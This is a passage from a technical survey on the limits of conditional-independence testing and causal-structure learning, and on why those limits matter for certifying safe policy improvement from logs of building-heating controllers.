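This theorem applies to tests that limit false claims of dependence. A certificate instead needs a procedure that limits false claims of independence and still detects independence when it exists. The derivation below, which is not a published theorem, shows that no such procedure exists for a continuous Z.

In one environment, Z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and X and Y are separate fair coin tosses with values 0 and 1, so X and Y are independent given Z. In a second environment, Z and X behave the same way, but the range of Z is divided into N equal cells, each with a hidden coin that is tossed only once. Y equals X throughout a cell if its coin lands heads, and is the opposite of X if it lands tails. Once the coins are tossed, X and Z together determine Y.

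If no two of the n observations in a log from the second environment fall into the same cell, each value of Y depends on a hidden coin that affects no other observation. To anyone who cannot see the hidden coins, each Y is then a fair coin flip, independent of X, Z and the rest of the log, so the log has exactly the distribution it would have in the first environment. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of observations, and each pair shares a cell with probability 1/N, so the chance that at least one pair does is at most n²/(2N).

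Suppose a procedure declares independence with probability p in the first environment. Averaged over all ways the hidden coins can land, it must declare independence in the second with probability at least p − n²/2N, and for at least one arrangement of the coins it does so at least as often as the average. In that arrangement the declaration is false. If the procedure may make false declarations with probability at most δ, then

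p ≤ δ + n²/(2N).

With 10,000 observations and 10 billion cells, the last term is 0.005, so at δ = 0.05 the procedure can recognise true independence at most 5.5 percent of the time. If the temperatures span ten degrees, each cell is a billionth of a degree wide. A log of several hundred thousand observations would contain some pairs from the same cell, but the procedure has to be safe for every N, and a larger N removes those pairs. Letting N go to infinity shows that p cannot exceed δ.

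The nearest published counterpart is an exercise without a conditioning variable in the book by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Its null hypothesis is that Y is exactly some function of a continuous X. Any test that is valid at level α rejects this hypothesis with probability at most α, even when X and Y are independent. So even with only two variables, no test can establish independence, although a permutation test can establish dependence.

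This dependence breaks the proof behind SPIBB, because the pooled prediction of 0.5 has an L1 error of 1 everywhere. The pooled model can still estimate a policy's value correctly. A policy that reacts only to coarse differences in Z passes through millions of cells in which Y equals X and about as many in which it does not, so Y is 1 about half the time, as the pooled model predicts. The derivation rules out certifying independence, and therefore rules out certificates that require independence to hold exactly at each state.

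A building whose behaviour reverses every billionth of a degree is also implausible. Ruling it out is reasonable for temperatures, but it requires assuming smoothness. That assumption is harder to justify when Z consists of many separate switches. Thirty-four binary variables have more than 17 billion configurations, and neighbouring ones need not behave alike. In the valve example, opening one more valve always reversed the outcome.

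### Guarantees that hold only in the long run

Most tests used in practice have a weaker guarantee than the theorem's. The three versions of this weaker guarantee differ in what the user may conclude from a log of a given length.

A test has finite-sample level α if, at every sample size, it rejects with probability at most α under every distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis. It has uniform asymptotic level α if the highest of these rejection probabilities falls to α or below as the sample grows, so beyond some sample size the error rate is at most slightly above α for every such distribution. Pointwise asymptotic level requires only that the error rate settle at α or below for each distribution. The sample size this takes can have no upper bound across distributions, so even with 10 billion observations, the test may wrongly reject independence more than half the time under some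 distributions.

Shah and Peters's theorem covers the first two versions. The third remained open for years, and results on testing for a zero mean gave reason for hope. If the variance is finite, the ordinary t-test has pointwise level, and its power against every other mean tends to 1 as the sample grows. Yet Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no test with uniform level has any power over the same class of distributions. Conditional independence might have behaved the same way, and two papers published in 2011 and 2012 made claims that implied it did, but both proofs contained errors.

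In September 2026, Sutherland proved in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that for every test with pointwise level α, and every margin above α, however small, there is a dependent distribution for which the test's power stays within that margin in the long run. At α = 0.05, an analyst who treats a failure to reject as proof of independence will therefore miss some forms of dependence almost 95 percent of the time, even with an unlimited log. The result holds even if the dependent distributions must have smooth densities and the test needs the right level only for independent distributions that vary continuously with Z.

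The proof assumes a consistent test, one whose power tends to 1 against every dependence, and derives a contradiction. It divides the range of Z into narrow stripes, with X and Y both low in the odd stripes and both high in the even ones, so X and Y are independent given Z. But as the stripes get narrower, any fixed test on a fixed number of observations gives almost the same results as it would if X and Y were jointly low or jointly high at random, whatever the value of Z, in which case they would be dependent given Z.

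Sutherland then divides the range of Z into infinitely many regions with rapidly shrinking probabilities. She puts real dependence into the first region, finds a sample size at which the test usually rejects, and replaces the dependence with stripes so fine that the test still rejects at that size. She does the same in each later region with a larger sample, making the region too rare to affect the earlier samples. The resulting distribution is conditionally independent, yet the test wrongly rejects independence at infinitely many sample sizes.

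The word "quite" in the title refers to a positive result. Sutherland defines a measure of dependence, Δ, that lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0 only under conditional independence. She also gives an estimate of it that converges to the true value for every distribution. The user picks a threshold τ, and the test rejects at random with a probability that rises with the estimate. In the long run the rejection probability is

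α + (1 − α) · min(1, Δ/τ).

With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the test eventually detects any dependence with Δ of at least 0.1. When Δ = 0.02, it detects the dependence in only 24 percent of logs, compared with the 5 percent rejection rate allowed under independence. Lowering the threshold as the sample grows would eventually catch every dependence, but the test would then reject independence more than 5 percent of the time for some independent distribution.

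Pointwise-valid tests are more useful than uniformly valid ones, which have no power, but they still do not give the error probability a certificate needs. The certificate's δ applies to logs of the length the operator has. A pointwise-valid test's error rate converges at an unknown speed as logs get longer, so the test gives no error probability for any particular length.

### How practical tests go wrong

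The distributions in these proofs are artificial, so the theorems do not explain why tests so often fail on ordinary data. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) studies these failures in a popular family of tests based on kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two data points are. The simplest relative of these tests is the generalised covariance measure, which Shah and Peters proposed in the same paper as their theorem. It uses regression to predict X and Y separately from Z, multiplies the two prediction errors for each observation, and checks whether the products average to zero.

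Such a test can fail in either direction. If both regressions miss part of the influence of Z, their residuals vary together and look like a dependence between X and Y. The generalised covariance measure is reliable in this case only if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of observations. With 10,000 observations, the product must be well below 0.0001, which holds if each error is well below 0.01. In a simulation by He and colleagues, the kernel test wrongly reported dependence 21 percent of the time when the regressions and the suspected dependence involved the same component of Z, and 10 percent of the time when they involved different ones. If the quality of the regressions stays fixed while the number of test observations grows, the test becomes practically certain to reject independence wrongly.

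The second kind of failure is worse for a certificate because the test misses a real dependence. He and colleagues simulated two quantities whose correlation, given Z, follows a sine wave, so it is positive for some values of Z, negative for others, and zero on average. The generalised covariance measure cannot detect this dependence at any sample size. In the building, an open connecting door might let room 3 warm room 2 on some days and cool it on others. This differs from two causal effects cancelling exactly, which leaves no dependence for any test to find. The kernel test can detect the sine wave if it compares observations over the right range of Z. Too wide a range mixes positive and negative correlations, and too narrow a range leaves too few observations to compare.

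The range can be chosen from data by finding the one that gives the strongest signal on a separate part of the log. He and colleagues found that this raises power. But when the regressions were poor because they had only 200 training points, the search tended to pick ranges in which regression errors looked like dependence, and false rejections rose sharply. With 1,000 training points, false rejections stayed under control. He and colleagues also proved that if the average behaviour of X and Y at each value of Z is known exactly, a kernel test can have a valid level at every sample size and still detect every fixed dependence, given enough data, so the whole difficulty lies in learning that average behaviour.

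### Assumptions that make testing possible

Every way around the theorem restricts the distributions that the test has to allow for. The oldest restriction is a parametric model, such as a joint normal distribution, in which conditional independence is equivalent to a single correlation being zero. Four other restrictions require weaker assumptions.

The first is that Z is discrete. The analyst groups the log by the value of Z and runs a permutation test within each group. Sutherland proves that, for any discrete Z, a test of this kind can have a valid level at every sample size and detect every fixed dependence in the long run. The test needs repeated values of Z. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in another exercise that its power is at most α plus the probability that at least two observations share a value of Z. The table applies this bound to 10,000 observations spread evenly over the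 configurations of several binary variables, at a level of 5 percent.

| Binary variables in Z | Configurations | Expected pairs with the same Z | Upper limit on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 48,800 | none |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 48 | practically none |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 0.047 | 9.7 percent |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | 0.00005 | 5.005 percent |

A discrete Z made up of thirty or more binary variables is almost as hard to handle as a continuous one. Even where no limit applies, a test may have low power. With twenty variables, the whole log contains about 48 pairs to compare.

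When Z is continuous, analysts usually assume smoothness, meaning that the distribution of X changes little when Z changes little. Observations with similar values of Z are then almost interchangeable, and the analyst can shuffle within narrow bins. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the error rate is then at most α + Lh√(2n), where h is the width of the bins and L limits how fast the distribution of X may change with Z. For this bound to exceed α by no more than one percentage point when n = 10,000 and L = 1, h must be at most about 0.00007. A range of length 1 then has about 14,100 bins, and about 3,500 pairs of observations share a bin. With three continuous variables, there would be 2.8 trillion bins, and almost certainly no two observations would share one.

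Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, let the analyst choose bins based on the observed values of Z, so each observation can be paired with a neighbour. They show that for smooth distributions, bins of two lose at most a constant factor in power compared with the best possible test, but the analyst must still be right about the smoothness.

A shape constraint does not require a number like L. In *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity*, Hore, Soloff and colleagues (2026) assume only that larger values of Z make larger values of X more likely, as with smoking and the risk of certain diseases. Their test forms pairs of observations in which the second has the higher Z. If X and Y are independent given Z, the second should usually also have the higher X. The analyst may use Y to choose pairs in which this order is likely to fail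 if X also depends on Y. The test then repeatedly swaps the X values within randomly chosen pairs, and rejects conditional independence if the real data violate the expected order more strongly than nearly all the swapped versions. Hore and colleagues prove that the chance of a false rejection stays within the chosen level at every sample size.

The fourth assumption is that the distribution of X given Z is known. The conditional randomisation test of Candès and colleagues uses this distribution to draw many artificial sets of X values, with one value for each observation. It then computes the same measure of association with Y for the real set and for each artificial set. If X is irrelevant given Z, the real set is another draw from the same distribution, so its measure ranks in the top 5 percent only 5 percent of the time.

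In most sciences the distribution of X given Z has to be estimated, and the exact error guarantee is then lost, as Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*. When X is an action in a log, the distribution can be known exactly if the controller picked its actions at random and recorded the probabilities it used, and if Z includes everything it reacted to. For example, the log might record that the controller heats room 1 with probability 0.5 when all the rooms are cold.

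One complication is that actions change later states, so redrawing all the actions in a log at once would not be valid. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues study tests that proceed one observation at a time, which suits a log better. At each step the program draws a dummy action from the recorded probabilities and compares how well a fixed predictor forecasts Y from the real action and from the dummy. It multiplies a running score by

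1 + λ · (error with the dummy − error with the real action),

where λ is small enough to keep the factor from going negative. If the action is irrelevant, the real action and the dummy are interchangeable, and the expected factor is 1. A score that starts at 1 then reaches 20 with probability at most 5 percent, however long the test runs. This works for arrows that leave the action, such as the one from the heater to room 3. It does not work for the arrow from room 3 to room 2, because no controller drew the temperature of room 3 from known probabilities.

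### Which assumptions help a certificate

The last three assumptions restore a limit on false claims of dependence, but the hidden coins show that they do not restore one on false claims of independence. In the environment with hidden coins, X is a fair coin at every value of Z. Its distribution is therefore smooth, known exactly, and consistent with the shape constraint, which allows the distribution to stay the same as Z rises. All three assumptions hold, yet the log still looks like one in which X and Y are independent. Even with a complete record of action probabilities, an operator could not establish that an action has no effect on Y at a given state.

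| Assumption | Limits false claims of dependence | Excludes the hidden coins |
|---|---|---|
| Z is discrete and its values recur often | yes | yes |
| The distribution of X changes slowly with Z | approximately | no |
| X tends to rise with Z | yes | no |
| The distribution of X given Z is known | yes | no |

A smoothness assumption excludes the hidden coins only if it covers the joint distribution of X and Y, so that the relation between them cannot reverse from one cell to the next. Observations with similar values of Z then carry information about one another. Even so, the analyst can conclude only that any remaining dependence is weaker than some stated amount, because they cannot rule out a very weak dependence from a finite log. The same is true when Z is discrete. Tests that take dependence as their null hypothesis are designed to establish a bound of this kind.

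The problems in the literature on safe policy improvement, such as Taxi, SysAdmin and Stock-Trading, are mostly tabular, with finitely many states and actions. The discrete exception covers these tabular problems, so the theorem of Shah and Peters does not apply to them. This is true only if the table describes the real environment. If someone produced the table by rounding temperatures to "cold" and "warm", variables that are independent given the exact temperatures may be dependent given the rounded ones. For example, room 3 may be irrelevant once the exact temperature of room 1 is known, but if the log records only that room 1 was warm, a warm room 3 suggests that room 1 was warmer than usual.

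In a tabular problem, the obstacle is the number of configurations. Suppose we test whether room 3 affects room 2 in the ten-room building, given Z, which consists of the other nine rooms and the action. Z has 2,048 configurations, and room 3 can be cold or warm, so there are 4,096 combinations, exactly as many as the state-action pairs in flat SPIBB. To estimate all the probabilities to within 0.1, with an overall error probability of 0.05, the log would have to contain about 600 visits to each combination, or 2.5 million evenly spread transitions. A test that assumes nothing about the structure therefore requires data for every entry in the full table, which the structure was meant to make unnecessary.

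The cap on the in-degree reduces the data needed. With at most two parents per variable, the pairwise test involves at most four rooms at once. That leaves 64 combinations, so one such comparison needs about 25,000 transitions for the same accuracy. Nearly all of this hundredfold reduction comes from assuming that the other six rooms do not matter, and confirming that assumption from the log would require the 2.5 million transitions.

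## The view that causal structure needs more than passive observation

Even a log long enough to show exactly which variables are independent could lead to a false certificate. If the baseline reacted to something nobody recorded, an action can strongly affect an outcome and still be independent of it in the log.

### A strong effect with zero correlation

Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, give an example about smoking. X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z stands for all their common causes, which nobody observed. All three are normally distributed with variance 1, and

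X = aZ + noise,

Y = bX + cZ + noise.

The direct effect of smoking (X) on disease (Y) is b. Their correlation is b + ac, because Z influences both. With b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, the path through Z contributes 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72, so the correlation is exactly zero. For these variables zero correlation means independence, so no test can find a connection between X and Y at any sample size. But if an experimenter set X, Z would no longer influence it, and Y would rise by 0.72 for every unit increase in X.

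The same thing can happen in a heating log. Suppose a controller reads an outdoor sensor, but the log omits the weather. The weather is cold in half of all steps. The controller heats a room with probability 0.9 in cold weather and 0.1 in mild weather. In both cases, heating raises by 0.4 the probability that the room becomes warm. The table gives the expected counts for 10,000 steps.

| | Steps with heating | Room warm afterwards | Steps without heating | Room warm afterwards |
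|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold weather | 4,500 | 2,025 (45%) | 500 | 25 (5%) |
| Mild weather | 500 | 475 (95%) | 4,500 | 2,475 (55%) |
| All steps, as logged | 5,000 | 2,500 (50%) | 5,000 | 2,500 (50%) |

A structure learner would drop the arrow from the heater to the temperature. Suppose the reward is 1 for a warm room, minus 0.1 for heating. The baseline earns 0.45 per step. The learned model predicts 0.50 for a policy that never heats, but that policy would earn 0.30. Flat SPIBB, which avoided the false certificate in the valve example, makes the same mistake here because the log contains thousands of steps without heating. SPIBB's proof assumes that the baseline reacted only to the recorded state, which is not true of this controller.

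### What faithfulness allows

Researchers who infer causal graphs from passive data usually make two assumptions. Under the Markov assumption, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, once its direct causes are known. Under faithfulness, every independence in the data reflects a missing causal path and not effects that cancel, which rules out the smoking example by assumption.

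If Z comes before X and X before Y, there are eight possible graphs for the three variables. Under faithfulness, X and Y are independent in three of them, and none of the three has an arrow from X to Y. An analyst who finds X and Y independent can therefore conclude that X does not cause Y. If they are dependent, the analyst can't tell whether X causes Y, because Z alone might explain the dependence. Without faithfulness, even unlimited observations would not justify concluding from independence that X does not cause Y.

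Robins and colleagues proved that this procedure is right in the long run for every faithful distribution, but that no sample size guarantees its accuracy. For any sample size, there is a faithful distribution with a large causal effect in which X and Y are so nearly independent that the procedure will probably report no effect. The result holds for every procedure, even if X and Y take only two values each, so it does not depend on the difficulty of testing independence given a continuous variable. It also means that no method can produce confidence intervals that contain the true effect with the stated probability for every faithful distribution and also narrow to that effect as data accumulate. For linear models with normal noise, Robins and colleagues showed that recording more variables does not help as long as further hidden causes remain possible.

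They found the same problem when the time order is unknown, even when the data include every common cause. A log of transitions mostly avoids this problem because the current state comes before the next one. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) points out, in a three-variable example, that if the order is known and there are no hidden variables, an analyst only has to test whether each arrow's coefficient is zero and doesn't need to assume faithfulness. The problem returns if the log contains hourly averages and the rooms affect one another within the hour. Otherwise, hidden causes are the main threat to a certificate.

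### The cost of a near-cancellation

Suppose that b is 0.73 instead of 0.72. The distribution is now faithful, and the correlation is 0.01. The standard test uses Fisher's transformation of the sample correlation r, ½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is roughly normal with variance 1/(n − 3). To detect a correlation of 0.01 with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, an analyst needs

n = 3 + ((1.960 + 0.842)/0.010)² ≈ 78,500 observations.

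If Z were in the log, the analyst could hold it constant, and about 75 observations would be enough to detect the effect of X. With b = 0.721, the correlation is 0.001, and detecting it takes about 7.8 million observations. An analyst with 78,500 observations would miss it 94 percent of the time. The required number of observations has no upper limit, because b can be arbitrarily close to 0.72. An analyst who detects the correlation still learns nothing about the size of the effect, because the procedure then returns "no conclusion".

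### The defence of faithfulness

Defenders of faithfulness answer that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. The values of a, b and c that satisfy b = −ac form a surface in three-dimensional space, and a surface has no volume. Any smooth probability distribution over the possible values therefore gives exact cancellation a probability of zero. Robins and colleagues add that many statisticians already rely on faithfulness without saying so, for example when they drop a variable from a causal study because its regression coefficient is small.

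This argument depends on how likely the analyst thinks it is that some arrows are missing. Suppose an analyst is sure that all three arrows exist and considers all values of a, b and c between −1 and 1 equally likely. If the correlation turns out to be almost exactly zero, b must be close to −ac. About 15 percent of the possible pairs of a and c give a product larger than 0.5 in size, so the analyst should assign that probability to a direct effect of that size. To conclude that there is no effect, the analyst must have given some probability in advance to graphs without confounding. Robins and colleagues report that if this probability is small relative to the sample size, a Bayesian analysis also fails to reach a decision. In the heating example, this probability should be zero, because the operator knows that the weather affects both the controller and the room.

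A stronger assumption can restore guarantees at a fixed sample size. In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes (2003) require every partial correlation (the correlation left after a linear adjustment for other variables) to exceed some fixed λ in absolute value, unless the graph forces it to be zero. They proved that standard algorithms then become uniformly reliable, even with hidden confounders. With λ = 0.01, about 130,000 observations limit both false positives and false negatives to 5 percent in a single test, so a test that finds no correlation becomes real evidence that an arrow is missing. But the user has to supply λ, and the assumption rules out weak arrows, which may well exist.

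*A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) allows weak arrows. Its assumption applies only to sets of three variables that are all directly connected. It requires the relevant partial correlations to be at least k times the direct effect, so that a weak correlation implies a weak effect. The near-cancellation above has a ratio of 0.01/0.73, or about 0.014, so k = 0.1 would exclude it. With enough data, any arrows the paper's algorithm misses are weak, and a certificate can tolerate small errors of this kind. Wang and Spirtes (2021) extend the result to discrete variables and to smooth distributions of any shape. They measure an arrow's strength by the L1 distance, which the SPIBB proof also uses.

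But both results assume that the data include every common cause. For a log with a known time order, that assumption already makes faithfulness unnecessary. The k-triangle assumption therefore helps most when the order is unknown, and it does not solve the problem of hidden causes. The theorems also prove only that a sufficient sample size exists for each k. They do not give that size, which a certificate requires.

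### How common near-cancellations are

The measure-zero argument does not extend to strong faithfulness, because the region within λ of a surface has a positive volume. Uhler and colleagues studied how large this volume is. They considered linear models in which the coefficient of each arrow is equally likely to have any value between −1 and 1. For three families of graphs they proved that the share of models violating strong faithfulness is at least

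1 − (1 − λ)^m,

where m depends on the family and the number of variables p. For a tree, in which a single path connects any two variables, m is p − 1. For a single ring with no directed loop, it is p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2. For a graph in which one cause acts on one outcome through p − 2 intermediate variables, it is (p − 2)(2^(p−3) + 1). With λ = 0.01 the formulas give these minimum shares:

| | 5 variables | 10 variables | 20 variables |
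|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 3.9% | 8.6% | 17.4% |
| Ring | 10.5% | 37.0% | 85.3% |
| One cause, many intermediates, one outcome | 14.0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Not all of these violations would harm a certificate. A tree has no parallel paths to cancel, so its violations come from weak arrows, and missing a weak arrow does little damage. In a ring of ten variables, 10 of the 46 terms in m represent weak arrows and the other 36 represent cancellations. PC, the most widely used algorithm, also doesn't need every partial correlation to be large, and counting only the ones it needs lowers the bound for this ring to 24.5 percent. The calculation shows that near-cancellations can be common even when exact ones have probability zero, but it assumes an unknown order and no hidden variables, so it doesn't measure the risk in a transition log.

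Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, saw a related effect in simulations with 50 variables and 1,000 observations. A correlation-based algorithm quickly lost accuracy as the number of arrows per variable grew. They attribute this to larger parent sets, which tend to make individual partial correlations smaller. The review *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) likewise concludes that excluding exact cancellations is not enough to make structure learning reliable.

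### Systems that cancel by design

All these calculations treat the coefficients as independent random draws, but in a control system, someone has chosen one coefficient to offset another. A good thermostat adds heat when it is cold outside, so the room stays at nearly the same temperature. The small variation that remains is almost uncorrelated with the heater's output, although the heater keeps the room warm. The thermostat also compensates for a harsher winter or new windows, so the correlation stays near zero.

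Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, showed that control systems robustly violate faithfulness. In these systems, variables with strong causal links have correlations indistinguishable from zero, and other variables can be highly correlated without any direct link. Kennaway concludes that no method that requires faithfulness applies to them. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) also notes that effects cancel by design in engineered and evolved systems.

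This objection is serious for safe policy improvement because the baseline is often a controller tuned to keep a quantity steady. The better it does this, the weaker the correlation between its actions and that quantity, unless the log includes the disturbances it responds to. Faithfulness is then least plausible for the causal arrows from the action, which matter most to a certificate.

Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, propose replacing faithfulness with an assumption that can be learned from experiments. They use past randomised trials on similar problems to estimate how large a causal effect can be when the observed association is weak. An operator could do this if other buildings with similar controllers had tried heating at random. Soares and colleagues name the need for such trials as their method's main limitation.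 Without experiments, an operator can record more of what the baseline reacts to, or assume a limit on the strength of the confounding.

### What randomised actions identify

An operator who controls the data collection can test for causal effects more reliably. If the experimenter in the smoking example set X at random, nothing could link X to Z, so any remaining correlation between X and Y would have to come from X's effect on Y. Robins and colleagues point out that uniformly reliable tests then exist. For b = 0.73, with the same spread of X and the same test as before, about 28 observations would be enough instead of 78,500, even if Z were not recorded.

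The randomisation may depend on the situation, provided that the controller logs the probability of each action it takes. In the heating example these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The analyst divides each step's contribution by the probability of the action in that step, so that rare actions count for more. The warm steps after heating then add up to

2,025/0.9 + 475/0.1 = 7,000,

which estimates how many of the 10,000 steps would have been warm if the controller had always heated. The same calculation for steps without heating gives 25/0.1 + 2,475/0.9 = 3,000. Heating therefore raises the share of warm steps from 30 to 70 percent, which is the true effect. The log does not need to include the weather, because the probabilities already reflect how the controller reacted to it.

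This fails if the controller always heats in cold weather, since the log then has no cold steps without heating. It also fails if a caretaker overrides the controller after it has drawn an action and the log still records the controller's original probability. Many baselines, such as the one in Simão and Spaan's ring of eight computers, do not randomise.

Randomisation also measures only the net effect of an action under the conditions in the log. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) repeats a classic example by Hesslow, in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is another cause. If the two effects cancelled out, a randomised trial would find no average effect. A new policy that gave the pill only to women who could not become pregnant would still raise their risk. The analyst can discover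 this only if the log records which women could not become pregnant and includes enough of them.

### Hidden causes among the state variables

In the framework of Robins and colleagues, setting a variable removes the arrows into it and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Setting the heater at random therefore removes the confounding of the heater, but not of the room temperatures, which nobody set directly.

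Suppose the sun reaches room 3 first and room 2 an hour later. Each hour it shines on room 3 with probability 0.5, independently of other hours. The controller also heats room 3 in a random 10 percent of hours, and the room is warm if it gets sun or heating. Room 2 is warm if the sun shone on room 3 an hour earlier and cold otherwise, and no heat passes between the rooms. The log contains no data on sunlight. Room 3 is warm in 55 percent of hours, and the sun is shining in 50 of those 55, so room 2 is warm after 91 percent of the hours when room 3 was warm and never after an hour when room 3 was cold.

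A structure learner would draw an arrow from room 3 to room 2. The model would predict that a policy of always heating room 3 keeps room 2 warm 91 percent of the time, when the true figure is 50 percent. The controller logged the correct probability for every action, but those probabilities do not fix the error, which is in an arrow between two state variables. Flat SPIBB would make the same prediction, because its state also leaves out the sun.

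The random heating gives the analyst a way to find the error. Room 2 is warm half the time whether or not the controller heated room 3 an hour earlier, so heating room 3 has no effect on room 2. If that heating could affect room 2 only by warming room 3, then room 3 does not warm room 2, unless opposite effects cancel. But this check works only for state variables that some action changes. No action in the building changes the outdoor humidity, for example, so the analyst can't use the check to tell whether humidity affects the rooms or merely accompanies something that does.

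The analyst could also do without arrows between state variables by weighting each whole sequence of actions, using the product of the logged probabilities over all its steps. If those probabilities are correct, this gives unbiased estimates of a policy's value over the length of the sequence, even when hidden causes link the state variables. However, this method needs a much longer log. If the controller chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, only about one in a million of its 20-step sequences would match a given plan.

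## The view that uncertainty about structure belongs in the interval

An analyst who learns a graph from data and then treats it as known will be too confident in everything computed from it. Some statisticians therefore treat the graph as another unknown and widen the confidence interval to account for that uncertainty. If this worked, a safety certificate could rest on the interval, and nobody would have to vouch that the graph is correct.

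Most of this work addresses a simpler problem than certifying a policy that acts over many steps. An analyst has n independent observations of several variables and wants a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of X on Y, meaning the expected change in Y when someone raises X by one unit. If Y is the reward and the new policy raises X, an interval entirely above zero certifies the policy. To estimate the effect from passive data, the analyst has to adjust for the causes that X and Y share, usually by including them in a regression, and the graph shows which variables these are. Successive entries in a controller's log depend on one another, so the methods below would need further work before they could certify a controller.

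### Using the same data twice

Suppose an analyst measures ten unrelated quantities. A few of the 45 pairs will be correlated in the data by chance. A structure learner draws arrows between exactly these pairs, and an interval computed from the same data then seems to confirm the arrows.

Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022), in *Valid Inference after Causal Discovery*, measured how often this happens. They simulated independent normal variables and ran greedy equivalence search, an algorithm that adds and then removes arrows one at a time as long as this improves the graph's score. They picked one of the resulting arrows at random and computed the standard 95 percent interval for its effect. The true effect was zero, so the interval should have missed it in 5 percent of runs. With five variables, the miss rate fell to that level only after more than 2,000 observations. With ten or fifteen,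 it was still well above 5 percent at 10,000 observations.

The scoring rule explains these results. The algorithm adds an arrow between two variables when the squared t-statistic of their correlation exceeds ln n, which is 6.2 for 500 observations. The standard interval excludes zero whenever that statistic exceeds about 3.84, so practically every arrow the algorithm draws here comes with an interval that misses the truth. The miss rate for d variables is therefore roughly the chance that at least one pair passes,

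1 − (1 − q)^(d(d−1)/2),

where q is the probability that a standard normal variable is larger than √(ln n) in absolute value. The formula gives these miss rates:

| | 500 observations | 2,000 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 variables | 12% | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| 10 variables | 44% | 23% | 10% |
| 15 variables | 74% | 46% | 22% |

Gradu and colleagues found a milder form of the same pattern when some of the variables affected one another. The problem can be worse in graphs with many arrows. Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024), in *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*, simulated ten variables with about seven neighbours each. Intervals that ignored the search for a graph contained the true effect in fewer than 65 percent of runs at every sample size tested.

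Chance correlations are only part of the problem, because a wrong graph also changes what the interval estimates. Suppose a heater runs slightly more when a room is occupied, with a correlation of 0.1 between heating X and occupancy Z, and people also warm the room. In standardised units,

Y = bX + Z + noise,

where Y is the later temperature and the noise has variance 1. If the learner drops the arrow from occupancy to heating, the analyst regresses temperature on heating alone, and the slope converges to b + 0.1. An interval from 400 fresh observations would miss b about 29 percent of the time, and one from 4,000 would miss it more than 99 percent of the time. Both are valid intervals for b + 0.1, the quantity that the selected graph defines, but the new policy's reward depends on the true effect b.

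### Splitting the data or adding noise to the search

The simplest way to avoid using the same data twice is to learn the graph from one part and compute the interval from the rest. If a fraction p of the data is left for the interval, the interval widens by a factor of √(1/p), so an even split makes it 41 percent wider.

Splitting the data unevenly, with fewer observations for the search, widens the interval less. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) show in *The Price of Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* that if the search uses a number of observations proportional to n^(3/4), the interval is wider than one for a known graph by a factor of 1 plus a term that shrinks like n^(−1/4). With n^(3/4) observations for the search, the interval is about 5 percent wider when n is 10,000 and 13 percent wider when n is 400. But when n is 400, the algorithm learns the graph from only 89 observations, and a standard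 5 percent test on that many would detect the correlation between heating and occupancy only about 15 percent of the time. The interval is still nearly as narrow as before, but it is more likely to be an interval for b + 0.1.

Gradu and colleagues instead use all the data for both steps and make the search partly random. They score each candidate graph by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each arrow, and cap each observation's contribution so that replacing one observation changes a score by at most τ. They then add noise to the scores, in proportion to τ/ε, and choose the graph with the highest noisy score. Replacing one observation therefore changes the probability of choosing any given graph by at most a factor of e^ε. This property is called differential privacy, and computer scientists devised it to protect individuals in a dataset. Here it limits how closely the chosen graph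 can fit chance patterns in one sample.

To correct for what dependence remains, the analyst computes the standard interval at a stricter error level,

α̃ = (α − γ) · exp( −nε²/2 − ε · √(n · ln(2/γ)/2) ),

where α is the error rate the analyst wants and γ is any number between 0 and α. With 500 observations, ε = 1/√500, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the stricter level is about 0.0048. The interval then extends 2.82 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, which makes it 44 percent wider. Splitting gives the same width if it keeps 48 percent of the data for the interval. When Gradu and colleagues compared the two methods at equal widths, asking each to pick the true graph out of five, the noisy search did better in almost every setting. Its correction also doesn't grow with the number of candidate graphs. A smaller ε narrows the interval, but brings the choice of graph closer to a lottery.

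Both methods cover only the quantity defined by the selected graph. Gradu and colleagues accept this because every graph simplifies the real system, even one drawn by an expert. That is reasonable for a scientist who wants to describe data with a working model. But a precise estimate of b + 0.1 is of no use to an operator who needs to know what a policy change will do.

### Conditioning on the algorithm's choices

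Selective inference uses all the data for both steps without adding noise. The analyst works out which datasets would have led the algorithm to make the same choices, and judges the estimate only against those.

For example, suppose an algorithm draws an arrow only if the estimated effect is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, and the estimate is 2.2. The usual interval runs from 0.24 to 4.16 standard errors. A selective interval contains every true effect for which 2.2 would fall in the middle 95 percent of the estimates above 1.96. It runs from about −13.2 to 3.75, so an effect that looked clearly positive could easily be negative. If the estimate had been 4.0, the selective interval would have run from 1.65 to 5.96 and the usual one from 2.04 to 5.96. The correction can therefore be very large when the estimate is just above the cutoff, but it shrinks as the estimate rises.

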